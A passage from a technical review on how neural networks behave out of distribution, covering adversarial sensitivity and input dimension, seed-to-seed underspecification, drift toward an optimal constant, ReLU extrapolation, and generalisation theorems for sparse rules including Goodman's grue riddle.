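Their experiments suggest the effect is broader. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions. Then they searched for the smallest change that would flip the predicted class of each of 200 points. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor increased the change needed in directions off the data subspace but hardly affected the change needed within it. This is what one would expect if leftover starting weights cause the sensitivity. Weight decay also pushed the boundary between classes away from the data, and in theory it shrinks the slope by the same factor of (1 − ηλ)^T as in a linear model.

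Ordinary images come fairly close to the setting of the theorems. Melamed and colleagues find that 86 of MNIST's 784 directions contain 90% of its variance, as do 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Weights along the other directions still change during training, but slowly. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) likewise links adversarial vulnerability with the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension.

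### Does sensitivity grow with the number of inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Researchers have disagreed since about 2018 over whether these examples get easier to construct as the input dimension grows.

The case for growth starts with a single unit. Its d starting weights are typically about 1/√d in size, which keeps its output about the same size for any d. If an attacker changes every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by about d × ε/√d = ε√d. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel and the output moves by only about ε. A 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, so the attacker moves the output about 55 times as far as random changes would.

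In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove that this √d growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. To test whether it survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks of nearly the same structure on each size. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but sensitivity still grew in proportion to √d. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, which corresponds to an eightfold increase in sensitivity.

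Copying pixels adds no variation, so the largest images have 193,536 frozen directions that the originals lack. The experiment therefore tests the effect of frozen directions well, but it is a poor guide to the effect of real detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used adversarial training, a defence in which networks are trained on attacked images. As they strengthened the defence, sensitivity depended less on image size, and the dependence disappeared at about the point where accuracy began to fall. With real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at the original resolution than on shrunken copies. The extra inputs were useful once training discouraged the network from being sensitive to all of them.

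The main objection comes from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), which considers a "big MNIST" made by enlarging each digit b times per side. If every possible classifier of the original digits is vulnerable, with some probability, to changes of length ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable, with at least that probability, to changes of length bε. Enlarging an image also multiplies its length by b, so the limit on robustness, measured as change per pixel, stays the same. The paper attributes the extra vulnerability of networks trained on larger digits to weak training. It also finds that classifiers are far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than on enlarged digits of similar dimension, and attributes this to the complexity of the photographs.

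These results are compatible. The theorem about big MNIST concerns the best that any classifier could do, and a good classifier could average the copied pixels before classifying the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured what standard training produces, and they also attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers, not the images. On this evidence, more inputs make robustness harder to obtain with ordinary training, but needn't make it impossible.

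Later experiments complicate this picture but don't overturn it. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) finds that robustness generally falls as images get larger, but that under most attacks it is also lower for very small images, perhaps because networks overfit them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares defences on three image tasks at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels. Adversarial training gave the most robust model in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the most robust network at each size is usually one whose training constrains its sensitivity to input changes.

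High dimension can also hide errors unrelated to frozen directions. *Adversarial Spheres*, a study by Gilmer and colleagues described in the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, trained a network on a million points from two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million new points, but its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid. Most of the ellipsoid's axes were the wrong length, so parts of it cut through the spheres.

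If the boundary is Σ a_i x_i² = 1, getting every point right requires each a_i to lie between 0.59 and 1. But a random point in many dimensions usually has its squared length spread across all the coordinates, so its classification depends on roughly the average of the a_i. Testing on random samples can therefore check the average very accurately but miss individual a_i that are out of range. An attacker finds these errors by moving a point along one of the corresponding axes.

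### Equally accurate runs that diverge

D'Amour and colleagues show that networks also differ under shifts that, unlike adversarial examples, were not designed to fool them. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

A model can have a free direction even when it has few inputs. D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is the standard epidemic model, which has only two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.1 per day, then β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both fit the early data. The first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected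 at once, and the second with about 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D from which they started.

The two-sensor problem occurs many times over in genetics. A polygenic risk score is a linear rule that predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of one variant from every cluster of near-duplicates. The scores performed almost equally well on British participants in a large medical database. Their performance varied much more on participants the study classed as "non-British", and the ranking on the first group barely predicted the ranking on the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

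Image networks behave the same way, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the shift. The 50 networks that gave such different answers on ObjectNet averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues also tested them on corrupted photographs. Strong changes in brightness raised the standard deviation to only 0.3 points, but heavy pixelation raised it to 2.4. Accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't predict which runs would do best on corrupted ones. A larger network, pre-trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate and varied less on pixelated photographs, but it varied more on photographs with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8 for the smaller network.

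The seed can also change which shortcut a language model uses. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's agreement with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women, and compared this with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

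Even when the trained weights start at zero, a network's behaviour on shifted data can depend on random weights elsewhere in the network. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a network whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. These start at zero, and gradient descent finds the smallest ones that fit the data. As the network and dataset grow, two networks with different random hidden weights approach the same error on ordinary data. Yet for either network there is a shift, small compared with the inputs, that triples its error and barely affects the other's. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, so real networks are less independent than these two.

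More recent work mostly confirms that the results of one training run poorly predict those of the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change below a given size alters a network's answer. The share of test inputs with such a proof varied greatly between seeds. On MNIST, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, but on the Mars Frost dataset the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so choosing the best seed on one test set might not improve robustness on another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to the statistics used to compare medical-imaging models. In its simulations, a claim that one model outperforms another then needs stronger evidence.

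More reassuringly, *PolyPythias* (2025) finds that across fifty pre-training runs of language models, accuracy on standard benchmarks is generally consistent between seeds for models of the same size. The two exceptions coincided with sudden spikes in the training loss. But these accuracies are averages on familiar kinds of question, and consistent averages can hide disagreement on individual answers, as they did on ObjectNet.

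### Drift towards the best constant

Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards one fixed output, rather than scattering as they should if free directions were all that mattered. This fixed output, which they call the optimal constant solution, is the one that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. It is the class frequencies for a classifier, or the average label for a network trained on squared error.

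They trained networks on eight datasets, which included photographs, images of skin lesions, faces labelled by age, and product reviews. The shifts ranged from added blur to sketches of familiar objects and photographs from another country. They measured the size of each shift by training a second, simple classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier assigns to test inputs being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. Across the datasets, the networks' outputs tended to be closer to the optimal constant when the score was higher.

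The score measures how distinguishable two datasets are, which isn't always the same as how hard the new one is. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set containing only one kind of training image would score highly, although the network should handle it well. Their measure of distance from the constant also requires the test sets to have similar mixes of labels. The product review results need extra caution because, to enlarge the shift, they kept only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this probably exaggerates the drift.

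Some of the networks predicted both a value and a margin of uncertainty, and the margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant requires. This counts against the explanation that the outputs merely shrink towards zero, which for a classifier would mean equal probabilities.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to layers shrinking the representations of unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its incoming representation (the list of numbers that the previous layer produced) by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. In a trained network, the matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the representations of training inputs lie mostly along those. The representation of a rotated digit or a noisy photograph lies partly outside them, so the multiplication shrinks it more than it would a training input's. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until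 the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers set the input-dependent part of a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the optimal constant.

Weight decay would help produce this effect by shrinking responses to unused directions, but it can't be the only cause, because Kang and colleagues didn't use it on three of the eight datasets.

Their theory gives another cause. It covers deep ReLU networks with two classes and, at first, no biases. These networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Earlier work showed that gradient descent with very small steps moves such networks towards the smallest weights that still separate the classes by a given margin. In deep, wide networks, the resulting weight matrices are close to rank one, so each responds mostly to one direction. Kang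 and colleagues prove that if the representations of OOD inputs have almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small.

They then add a bias to the last layer and show that it is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training points closest to the boundary. If those points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant. For balanced classes, the sum is zero and the network predicts neither class. Both results are conditional, because the theorem doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs will miss the favoured direction. The evidence that they usually do comes from the experiments.

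Two experiments produced exceptions to the drift towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with a standard adversarial attack, the digits became easy to distinguish from the training set, but the network's outputs moved away from the constant. The representations had grown instead of shrinking, perhaps because the attack had aligned them with the weights. In the other experiment, a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when they contained impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into specks. With more noise, it predicted higher ages. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strongly activate a familiar feature, and the OOD score does not show when this happens.

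Where the drift does occur, a designer can use it. Kang and colleagues trained a network to classify images or abstain by predicting the reward for each option, which was +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant predictions are −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions approached these values and it abstained more often. For an ordinary classifier trained on the same images, the best constant prediction does not favour abstaining, and the classifier almost never abstained.

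### Straight lines far from the data

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each, so its output eventually follows a straight line along any ray from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that for an infinitely wide two-layer network trained with infinitesimal steps, the difference between the output's slope at distance t along the ray and its final slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the output almost as soon as the ray left the training data.

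Suppose such a network has learned x² between −1 and 1 and continues beyond that range with the curve's slope at x = 1, which is 2. At x = 3 it outputs 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it outputs 19 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of failure for quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. Networks with other activation functions did well when the activation function resembled the target, as tanh networks did on a tanh target.

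Linear targets are easier to extrapolate, but only if the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues prove that the infinitely wide network recovers a linear rule everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin. In their minimal example with d input variables, the network needs 2d well-chosen training points, twice as many as a linear model, because a ReLU unit can respond differently to x and −x. If an input variable was always positive in training, the data can still determine its weight in a linear model, but they don't fully determine how a ReLU network responds to negative values. In their experiments, errors were much larger when they held one input variable constant in training or restricted some variables to one sign.

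Straight-line growth also affects classifiers. *Exactness at Inference* reviews Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data, because their scores keep growing in the outermost regions, which never end. It also tests GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other, but a trained GELU network diverged in both directions.

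Small changes to the architecture can prevent this. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard spread, and most current language models use some version of it. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single such layer keeps the output within fixed limits, however far away the input is. The prediction can still be wrong, and if the true quantity rises without limit, the error does too.

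### Which result applies to which shift?

Network outputs drift towards a constant under some shifts and grow along a straight line under others. The drift occurs under rotation, blur and a change from photographs to sketches, which mainly alter the direction in which an input points and keep pixel values in their usual range. The straight-line growth occurs when Xu and colleagues keep the direction fixed and increase the distance from the origin. Kang and colleagues make the distinction explicit in their theory by limiting inputs to a maximum length. They need this limit because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases exactly doubles the output.

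Adversarial changes are a third case. Most changes off the data subspace have little effect on the output, because their contributions cancel or later layers discard them, but a search can find the few that do affect it. The average behaviour of a network on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor guide to its worst behaviour.

| Shift | What the output tends to do | What an observer needs to forecast it | When it is right |
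|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen input moves (linear model) | Changes in proportion to that input's weight | The starting weights and any weight decay | When the default effect happens to be true |
| An attacker makes a small change | Changes sharply | Access to the network or a similar one | Rarely, by design |
| Images become noisy, rotated or stylised | Drifts towards the optimal constant, with exceptions | The training labels and the loss | When the constant happens to be a good answer |
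| An input moves far out along a ray (plain ReLU network) | Follows a straight line | The slope just outside the data | When the true rule is also linear there and the data covered enough directions |

Drift towards the same constant can make networks' probabilities easier to forecast while leaving their labels close to random. It therefore need not conflict with the finding of D'Amour and colleagues that different runs gave different labels to half the ObjectNet images. Kang and colleagues averaged the distance between predicted probabilities and the constant over a whole test set, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared the top label on each image. If one run gives a photograph a 52% chance of being a cat and another gives it 48%, both are close to 50%, the constant for two balanced classes, but they produce opposite labels.

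Networks from different training runs can also agree far from the data and all be wrong. *Exactness at Inference* tests this with a radial chirp, a pattern of ripples whose spacing changes with distance from the centre. Once a model has recovered the exact form of the rule, the training data determine its answer at 56.3% of the distant test points. Ensembles of networks, which use disagreement between runs as a warning sign, were confidently wrong on those points.

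The most detailed forecast of OOD outputs is for networks that restore damaged images. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a formula for the restoration with the lowest average squared error among methods that use only small patches and treat every position alike. The researchers computed the formula from a set of 32-by-32 photographs of faces, trained a network on the same set, and compared the two on other kinds of image. When the noise was high, the formula's output for each image was very close to the network's. Each image contains thousands of numbers, but a 5-by-5 colour patch contains only 75, and patches of an unfamiliar picture may well resemble patches of a face.

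## When does a rule that uses few inputs provably carry over to new data?

The classical guarantee compares the training and test distributions on all the inputs at once, so it fails when an input that was constant in training varies at test time. But if a rule doesn't depend on that input, its output doesn't change. Aaronson and colleagues use this fact to prove that, for rules that use few inputs, the two distributions need to match only on the inputs those rules use.

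### The theorem for sparse rules

Suppose a model receives n inputs and answers yes or no. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Suppose also that the kind of rule is known in advance, such as a threshold on a weighted sum, but not which k inputs matter. Let D be the VC-dimension of that kind of rule on k inputs. For thresholds on a weighted sum of three inputs, D is 4, because these rules can produce all 16 possible labellings of some sets of four points, but can't produce all 32 labellings of any set of five.

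If the true rule is k-sparse, the theorem requires a number of training examples

m ≥ C · (D + k log n)/ε · log(1/δε)

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule of the expected kind that fits all the examples then has an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on every test distribution that matches it on the inputs that either the learned rule or the true rule uses. There are at most 2k of these, and the other inputs may change in any way.

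The proof first works out how many examples are enough on the training distribution. There are at most n^k ways to assign k of the n inputs to the rule, so the k-sparse rules form a union of at most n^k classes, each with VC-dimension D. Merging M such classes adds only about log M to the VC-dimension. If the union could label N points in all 2^N ways, at least one class would have to produce at least 2^N/M of those labellings, which a class of VC-dimension D can't do once N is much larger than D and log M. The union of the k-sparse rules has VC-dimension at most 4D + 10k ln n, and the classical theorem then gives the number of examples.

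The rest of the proof extends the guarantee to the test distribution. Let A be the set of inputs that either rule uses. Whether the two rules disagree on a case depends only on the values of the inputs in A. If those values have the same joint distribution in training and test, the rules disagree equally often in both.

For k = 3, k ln n rises only from about 21 to 41 as n goes from a thousand to a million, so the bound on the VC-dimension of three-input threshold rules rises from about 220 to 430. The VC-dimension of thresholds on a weighted sum of all n inputs is n + 1, which rises from 1,001 to 1,000,001 over the same range.

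Suppose the inputs are independent coin flips and the output is the XOR of three of them. On a random example, any wrong triple gives the right output half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong triples. The number of examples needed therefore grows slowly with the number of inputs. A thousand inputs contain about 166 million triples, and after 37 examples there is only about one chance in a thousand that any wrong triple still fits. A million inputs contain about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, but 67 examples reduce the chance to the same level.

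Finding the right triple may be much harder. With a million inputs, a program that tried every triple would have a billion times as many to check as with a thousand. The theorem covers only the number of examples, and Aaronson and colleagues leave explicit algorithms as an open problem.

### Why the learned rule's inputs matter too

A learned rule can fail on new data even when the *true* rule's inputs keep their distribution. Aaronson and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure as the red pixel. The correct output is x₁, the learned rule is x₁ XOR x₂, and x₂ is 0 throughout training but 1 throughout testing. The learned rule is then always wrong at test, although x₁ keeps its distribution. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the learned rule uses x₂, whose distribution has changed.

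Each consistent rule therefore has its own set of safe shifts. The rule x₁ is safe under any change in x₂, while x₁ XOR x₂ is safe only as long as x₂ stays at 0. Sparsity helps by reducing the number of rival rules. With ten frozen binary inputs and no restriction on the rule, the number of consistent rules had 616 digits. If rules may use at most two inputs, only 31 are left: x₁, plus three ways to combine it with each frozen input. If they may use only one input, x₁ is the only consistent rule.

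A rule with one input can still fail if inputs that were correlated in training stop being correlated. Suppose the true rule is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, each being 1 half the time. The rule x₂ fits the training data perfectly. If the two inputs become independent at test time, each is still 1 half the time, but the rule x₂ is right in only half of the cases. This is why the theorem requires the *joint* distribution to match. A user can find out which inputs the learned rule uses but usually doesn't know which ones the true rule uses, so they can't fully check this condition.

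### Partial overlap and noisy outputs

Real distributions rarely match exactly, even on a few inputs. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version that requires the weight ratio, computed only on the inputs that either rule uses, to be at least r. This version needs roughly 1/r times as many examples.

Considering only the inputs that the rules use can greatly reduce the number of examples required. Suppose there are 1,000 independent binary inputs, each of which is 1 half the time in training and 60% of the time at test. Two 3-sparse rules together use at most six of them. An event that depends only on those six inputs is at most (0.6/0.5)⁶ ≈ 3 times as likely at test as in training, so about three times as many examples are enough. Across all 1,000 inputs, however, the probability that more than 550 are 1 is below 0.1% in training and above 99.9% at test. The overall weight ratio is therefore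 below 0.001, and the general theorem would require over a thousand times as many examples.

Another version allows noisy outputs and doesn't assume that the true rule is sparse. Let opt be the lowest error that any k-sparse rule achieves on the training distribution, and λ the lowest sum of training and test error that a single k-sparse rule achieves. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a large enough sample then has a test error of at most

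(opt + λ)/r + ε

The overlap condition now applies to the inputs of the learned rule and of the rule that achieves λ, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/(r²ε²).

This guarantee is much weaker. If the best sparse rule is wrong 5% of the time in both settings, opt is 5% and λ is 10%. With perfect overlap, the bound on the learned rule's error is 15% plus ε, or three times the best rule's error. With r = 1/3 it is 45%, only slightly better than random guessing. If every output reverses at test time while the inputs stay the same, any rule's errors in the two settings add up to 100%, so the bound is useless.

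### Predicting incomes in another state

Aaronson and colleagues also trained models on US census survey data from 2024 to predict whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year. They used data on 81,451 people in California for training and validation, and tested the models on 58,797 people in Texas, all in the 30 occupations most common in the Californian data. The data had 711 columns, with a separate one for each category of a variable such as occupation. Only 287 came from the variables normally used for this task.

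They fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, with an L1 penalty on the total absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the model uses more columns when the penalty is weaker. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income groups, for some of the 17 penalties they tried.

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas | Gap (points) |
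|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% | 0.7 |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.7 |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% | 1.5 |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% | 2.3 |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% | 4.8 |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% | 10.3 |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns, around the point where the model began to use columns whose distributions differed more between California and Texas. A validation set from California would not have shown the later drop, since accuracy there stayed almost constant from 102 columns up.

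The results support preferring moderately sparse models, but not the claim that sparser models are always more robust. Below 102 columns, the gap stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and removing columns mostly made the model worse in both states. The number of columns can't fully explain the decline, because the gap more than doubled between 672 and 702 columns. An L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, so larger weights may account for much of that increase. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association. They measured the shift in each column separately, while the theorem concerns joint distributions, and they don't know which inputs the true rule uses.

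### Grue and the choice of inputs

Goodman's grue riddle raises a more basic problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains it with a gemmologist who has examined many emeralds before some date T and found them all green. The gemmologist could replace "green" with "grue" (green if examined before T, otherwise blue) in every note, and the notes would still be true. The notes support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses differ about the colour of the first emerald examined after T.

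Aaronson and colleagues turn this into a learning problem with two inputs, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The green rule simply outputs e. The grue rule needs both inputs, because it outputs e before T and 1 − e afterwards. A learner that selects the rule with fewer inputs chooses green, and if that is also the true rule, the theorem applies however the time changes.

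The answer depends on having e as an input. Suppose the learner instead receives t and g, where g equals e before T and 1 − e afterwards. These two inputs carry the same information as t and e, but now the grue rule just outputs g and the green rule needs both inputs, so a learner with the same preference for sparsity chooses grue.

The date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because people who start from "grue" and "bleen" need the same date to define "green". The two languages are symmetrical, so the form of the definitions can't settle which words to use for predictions. Goodman chose based on past practice. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have based many more predictions on it.

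Aaronson and colleagues instead assume that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This is reasonable for many instruments. A light sensor can measure colour without a clock, but a device that measured g would need one. However, the theorem can't justify this assumption about the inputs.

### From few inputs to few directions

Rotating the axes can destroy sparsity, because a rule that used one input may then depend on all n of them. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to subspace juntas, which use only k weighted sums of the inputs and have the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a k × n table of weights. The guarantee is the same as before, except that the training and test distributions now have to match, or sufficiently overlap, on the subspace spanned by the weight vectors of both rules, which has at most 2k dimensions. Rotating the axes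 does not affect this condition.

This version needs far more data. The table gives upper bounds on the VC-dimension of rules that compare a quadratic function with a threshold.

| What the quadratic function may use | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the inputs | about 250 | about 450 |
| Three weighted sums of the inputs | about 31,000 | about 31 million |
| All the inputs | 501,501 | about 5 × 10¹¹ |

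The bound for weighted sums is linear in n because the learner has to determine all 3n weights, not just pick three inputs from a list. A better proof could not remove this dependence, because even the simplest such rules, which check whether a single weighted sum is positive, have a VC-dimension of exactly n.

The function g also has to be reasonably simple. Suppose it outputs 1 when the whole-number part of a single weighted sum is odd, and 0 otherwise. Take points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis. If the weight on that axis is a binary fraction such as 0.101, each doubling shifts its digits one place left, so the label of each point is the next digit. For any sequence of labels, some weight produces it, so the VC-dimension is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by building g from a fixed number of polynomial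 thresholds, which still covers ReLU networks that act as classifiers.

Using subspaces only partly resolves the grue objection. It removes the dependence on linear changes of coordinates, but the change from e to g isn't linear. With t and g as inputs, a single threshold on one weighted sum can still give the grue rule but can't give the green rule.

The theorem also doesn't cover a network whose first layer still has random weights left over from initialisation. Those weights are part of W, so the learned rule depends on directions in which the training data never varied, and a shift along those directions breaks the matching condition.

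### No guarantee without an assumption

Any such guarantee has to assume something about the true rule. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the training inputs fill only some dimensions of a space and the test inputs fill more. For example, a network might learn to add three-digit numbers, where the fourth and fifth digits are always zero, and then have to add five-digit ones.

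They prove a "no-free-lunch" theorem about learned rules that fit the training data. If we add up such a rule's test error over every possible true rule that also fits the data, the total is the same for every learned rule. With yes-or-no outputs, any learned rule that fits the data is therefore right on half of the new inputs when averaged over the possible true rules, as in the earlier count of binary rules.

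Chen and colleagues state the theorem for any measure of error, but it holds only for measures that treat all mistakes alike. Suppose the possible outputs for a new input are 0, 1 and 2, and we use squared error. Answering 1 gives a total error of 2 across the three possible truths, while answering 0 gives 5. A middle answer can therefore do better on average, even when the data contain no information about the correct output.

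This is consistent with the sparse theorem because Chen and colleagues average over all possible true rules, most of which depend on the frozen inputs, whereas Aaronson and colleagues consider only shifts that leave the true rule's inputs unchanged, or nearly so.

Chen and colleagues also show how a preference for simple rules can fail. They analyse very wide networks with fixed random hidden weights, in which training changes only the output weights, starting from zero. Such a network learns roughly the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. This polynomial never uses an input that was frozen in training, so the network fails whenever the true rule depends on one. Suppose the true rule is 4x₁ + 3x₂, each input is 1 or −1, and x₂ is always 1 in training. The network learns 4x₁ + 3, which is off by 6 whenever x₂ is −1.

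A designer who knows that only the sum 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ matters can fix this by giving the model that sum as its only input. In training, the output is 7 when the sum is 1.4 and −1 when it is −0.2. The straight line through these points is five times the sum, which is the true rule. Chen and colleagues' version of this example doesn't work, because it also gives the model 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. The two inputs together carry the same information as x₁ and x₂, and 4x₁ + 3 is still the lowest-degree rule under the paper's definition.

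Addition shows that prior knowledge can be useful without involving sparsity. The answer depends on every digit, but each column works the same way, so a model that applies one procedure to every column can handle longer numbers. Chen and colleagues tested this with Transformers, which need some way to represent where each symbol is. A standard method based on the distance between symbols failed on longer inputs when the numbers or strings varied in length. They designed a different method that compares positions relative to markers such as "+" and "=". Transformers using this method could copy strings of six to ten symbols after training on strings of one to five. After long training on four-digit addition, they were almost perfect on five digits.

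A few long examples in the training data can also help a lot. Chen and colleagues argue that this is compatible with their theorem, because having a few such examples is fundamentally different from having none. For example, a few five-digit sums are enough to rule out a model that ignores every digit after the third.

With enough inputs and few examples, a classifier needs prior knowledge even without a distribution shift. *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning* (2013) considers two equally common classes with Gaussian inputs. In the limit of high dimension and small samples, a classifier without prior knowledge, such as knowledge of sparsity, does no better than chance.

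### Why should a few variables be enough?

No method works for every possible truth, so sparse rules can succeed only if the truth is often sparse. In his 2021 post *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, John Wentworth argues that it is. Early scientists studying how fast a sled slides down a hill would have had billions of candidate causes, including the phase of the moon and the footsteps of distant foxes. If they find that the sled always reaches the same speed when they hold a dozen variables fixed, then no other variable matters while those dozen stay fixed, because there is no variation left to explain. If they can predict the speed only to within 1%, the other variables can affect only that last 1%.

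This can hold even if the other variables have some influence. Rain affects the sled, but only by making the slope wet, so someone who knows how wet the slope is can ignore the rain. In a cell, almost any intervention slightly changes the levels of most proteins, although each protein interacts directly with only a few others. Wentworth attributes this small number of direct interactions to locality, since things interact directly only with what is nearby, and only so much can be nearby at once. Distant influences can also usually be summarised briefly. For example, the pull of a faraway star depends mostly on its total mass rather than the details of its plasma.

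Whether a rule is sparse therefore depends on which inputs the model receives. A model that receives the wetness of the slope may need one number where a model that receives only weather records needs hundreds. Scientists can also know the right dozen variables without knowing the rule. If they ran every test on a 10-degree slope, they would still need more experiments to find the speed at 30 degrees. The sparse theorem similarly requires overlap on the inputs that matter.

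The post also discusses inputs that are accidentally held constant, such as the air pressure around the sled. Wentworth argues that repeating the experiment elsewhere will usually vary such conditions, and that anything constant across all laboratories is probably constant wherever people use sleds. This is a reasonable defence of everyday predictions, but it fails in the cases that OOD generalisation is about, such as the first sled in space.

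Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, make a related argument from physics. The functions that describe the energy of physical systems are usually polynomials of degree two to four. Locality and symmetry simplify them further. For example, suppose a microphone records 1,000 successive air pressures, and the logarithm of a recording's probability is a quadratic function of them. A general quadratic has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact directly, 3,000 are left, and if the same law holds at every moment, just 4. (Lin and colleagues give 2n and 3 for the last two steps, which leaves out the linear terms.)

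A function with few coefficients can still depend on many inputs. The four-coefficient function uses all 1,000 pressures, so it isn't sparse in the theorem's sense. The rule for predicting one pressure from the others is sparse, because only that pressure's two neighbours matter.

Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the simplicity is easily lost, because discarding some of a simple system's variables, or observing only generic functions of them, usually leaves complicated relationships. This is the physical counterpart of the grue problem, since a simple law can look complicated in the wrong variables. Selection may also explain some of the apparent simplicity. People tend to study and name quantities they can predict, so the successes of science aren't a random sample of everything they could try to predict.

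*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the main issue in tasks such as image recognition is how networks find functions that recognise dog-sized objects from individual pixels, not low polynomial order. A few relevant variables may well exist for such a task, but the network has to construct them from its inputs before a preference for sparse rules can help.

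## Which kinds of simplicity help, and when does simplicity pick the wrong rule?

The number of inputs a rule uses is only one measure of its simplicity. A rule can use every input and still be simple in another sense, for example if it just adds them up. Work on OOD generalisation often uses three other measures.

The first kind of simplicity is low polynomial degree. If we write a rule as a sum of products of inputs, its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term. The second is short description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the rule in some fixed language. The third is a small norm, which means that the numbers specifying the rule, such as its coefficients or a network's weights, have a small sum of squares. People often treat a small norm as a stand-in for smoothness, which means that small changes in the input cause only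 small changes in the output.

### One dataset, three simplest rules

Suppose a model receives ten inputs, each 1 or −1. During training, four are fixed at 1, the other six vary freely, and the correct output is p, the product of those six. At least three rules fit this data perfectly.

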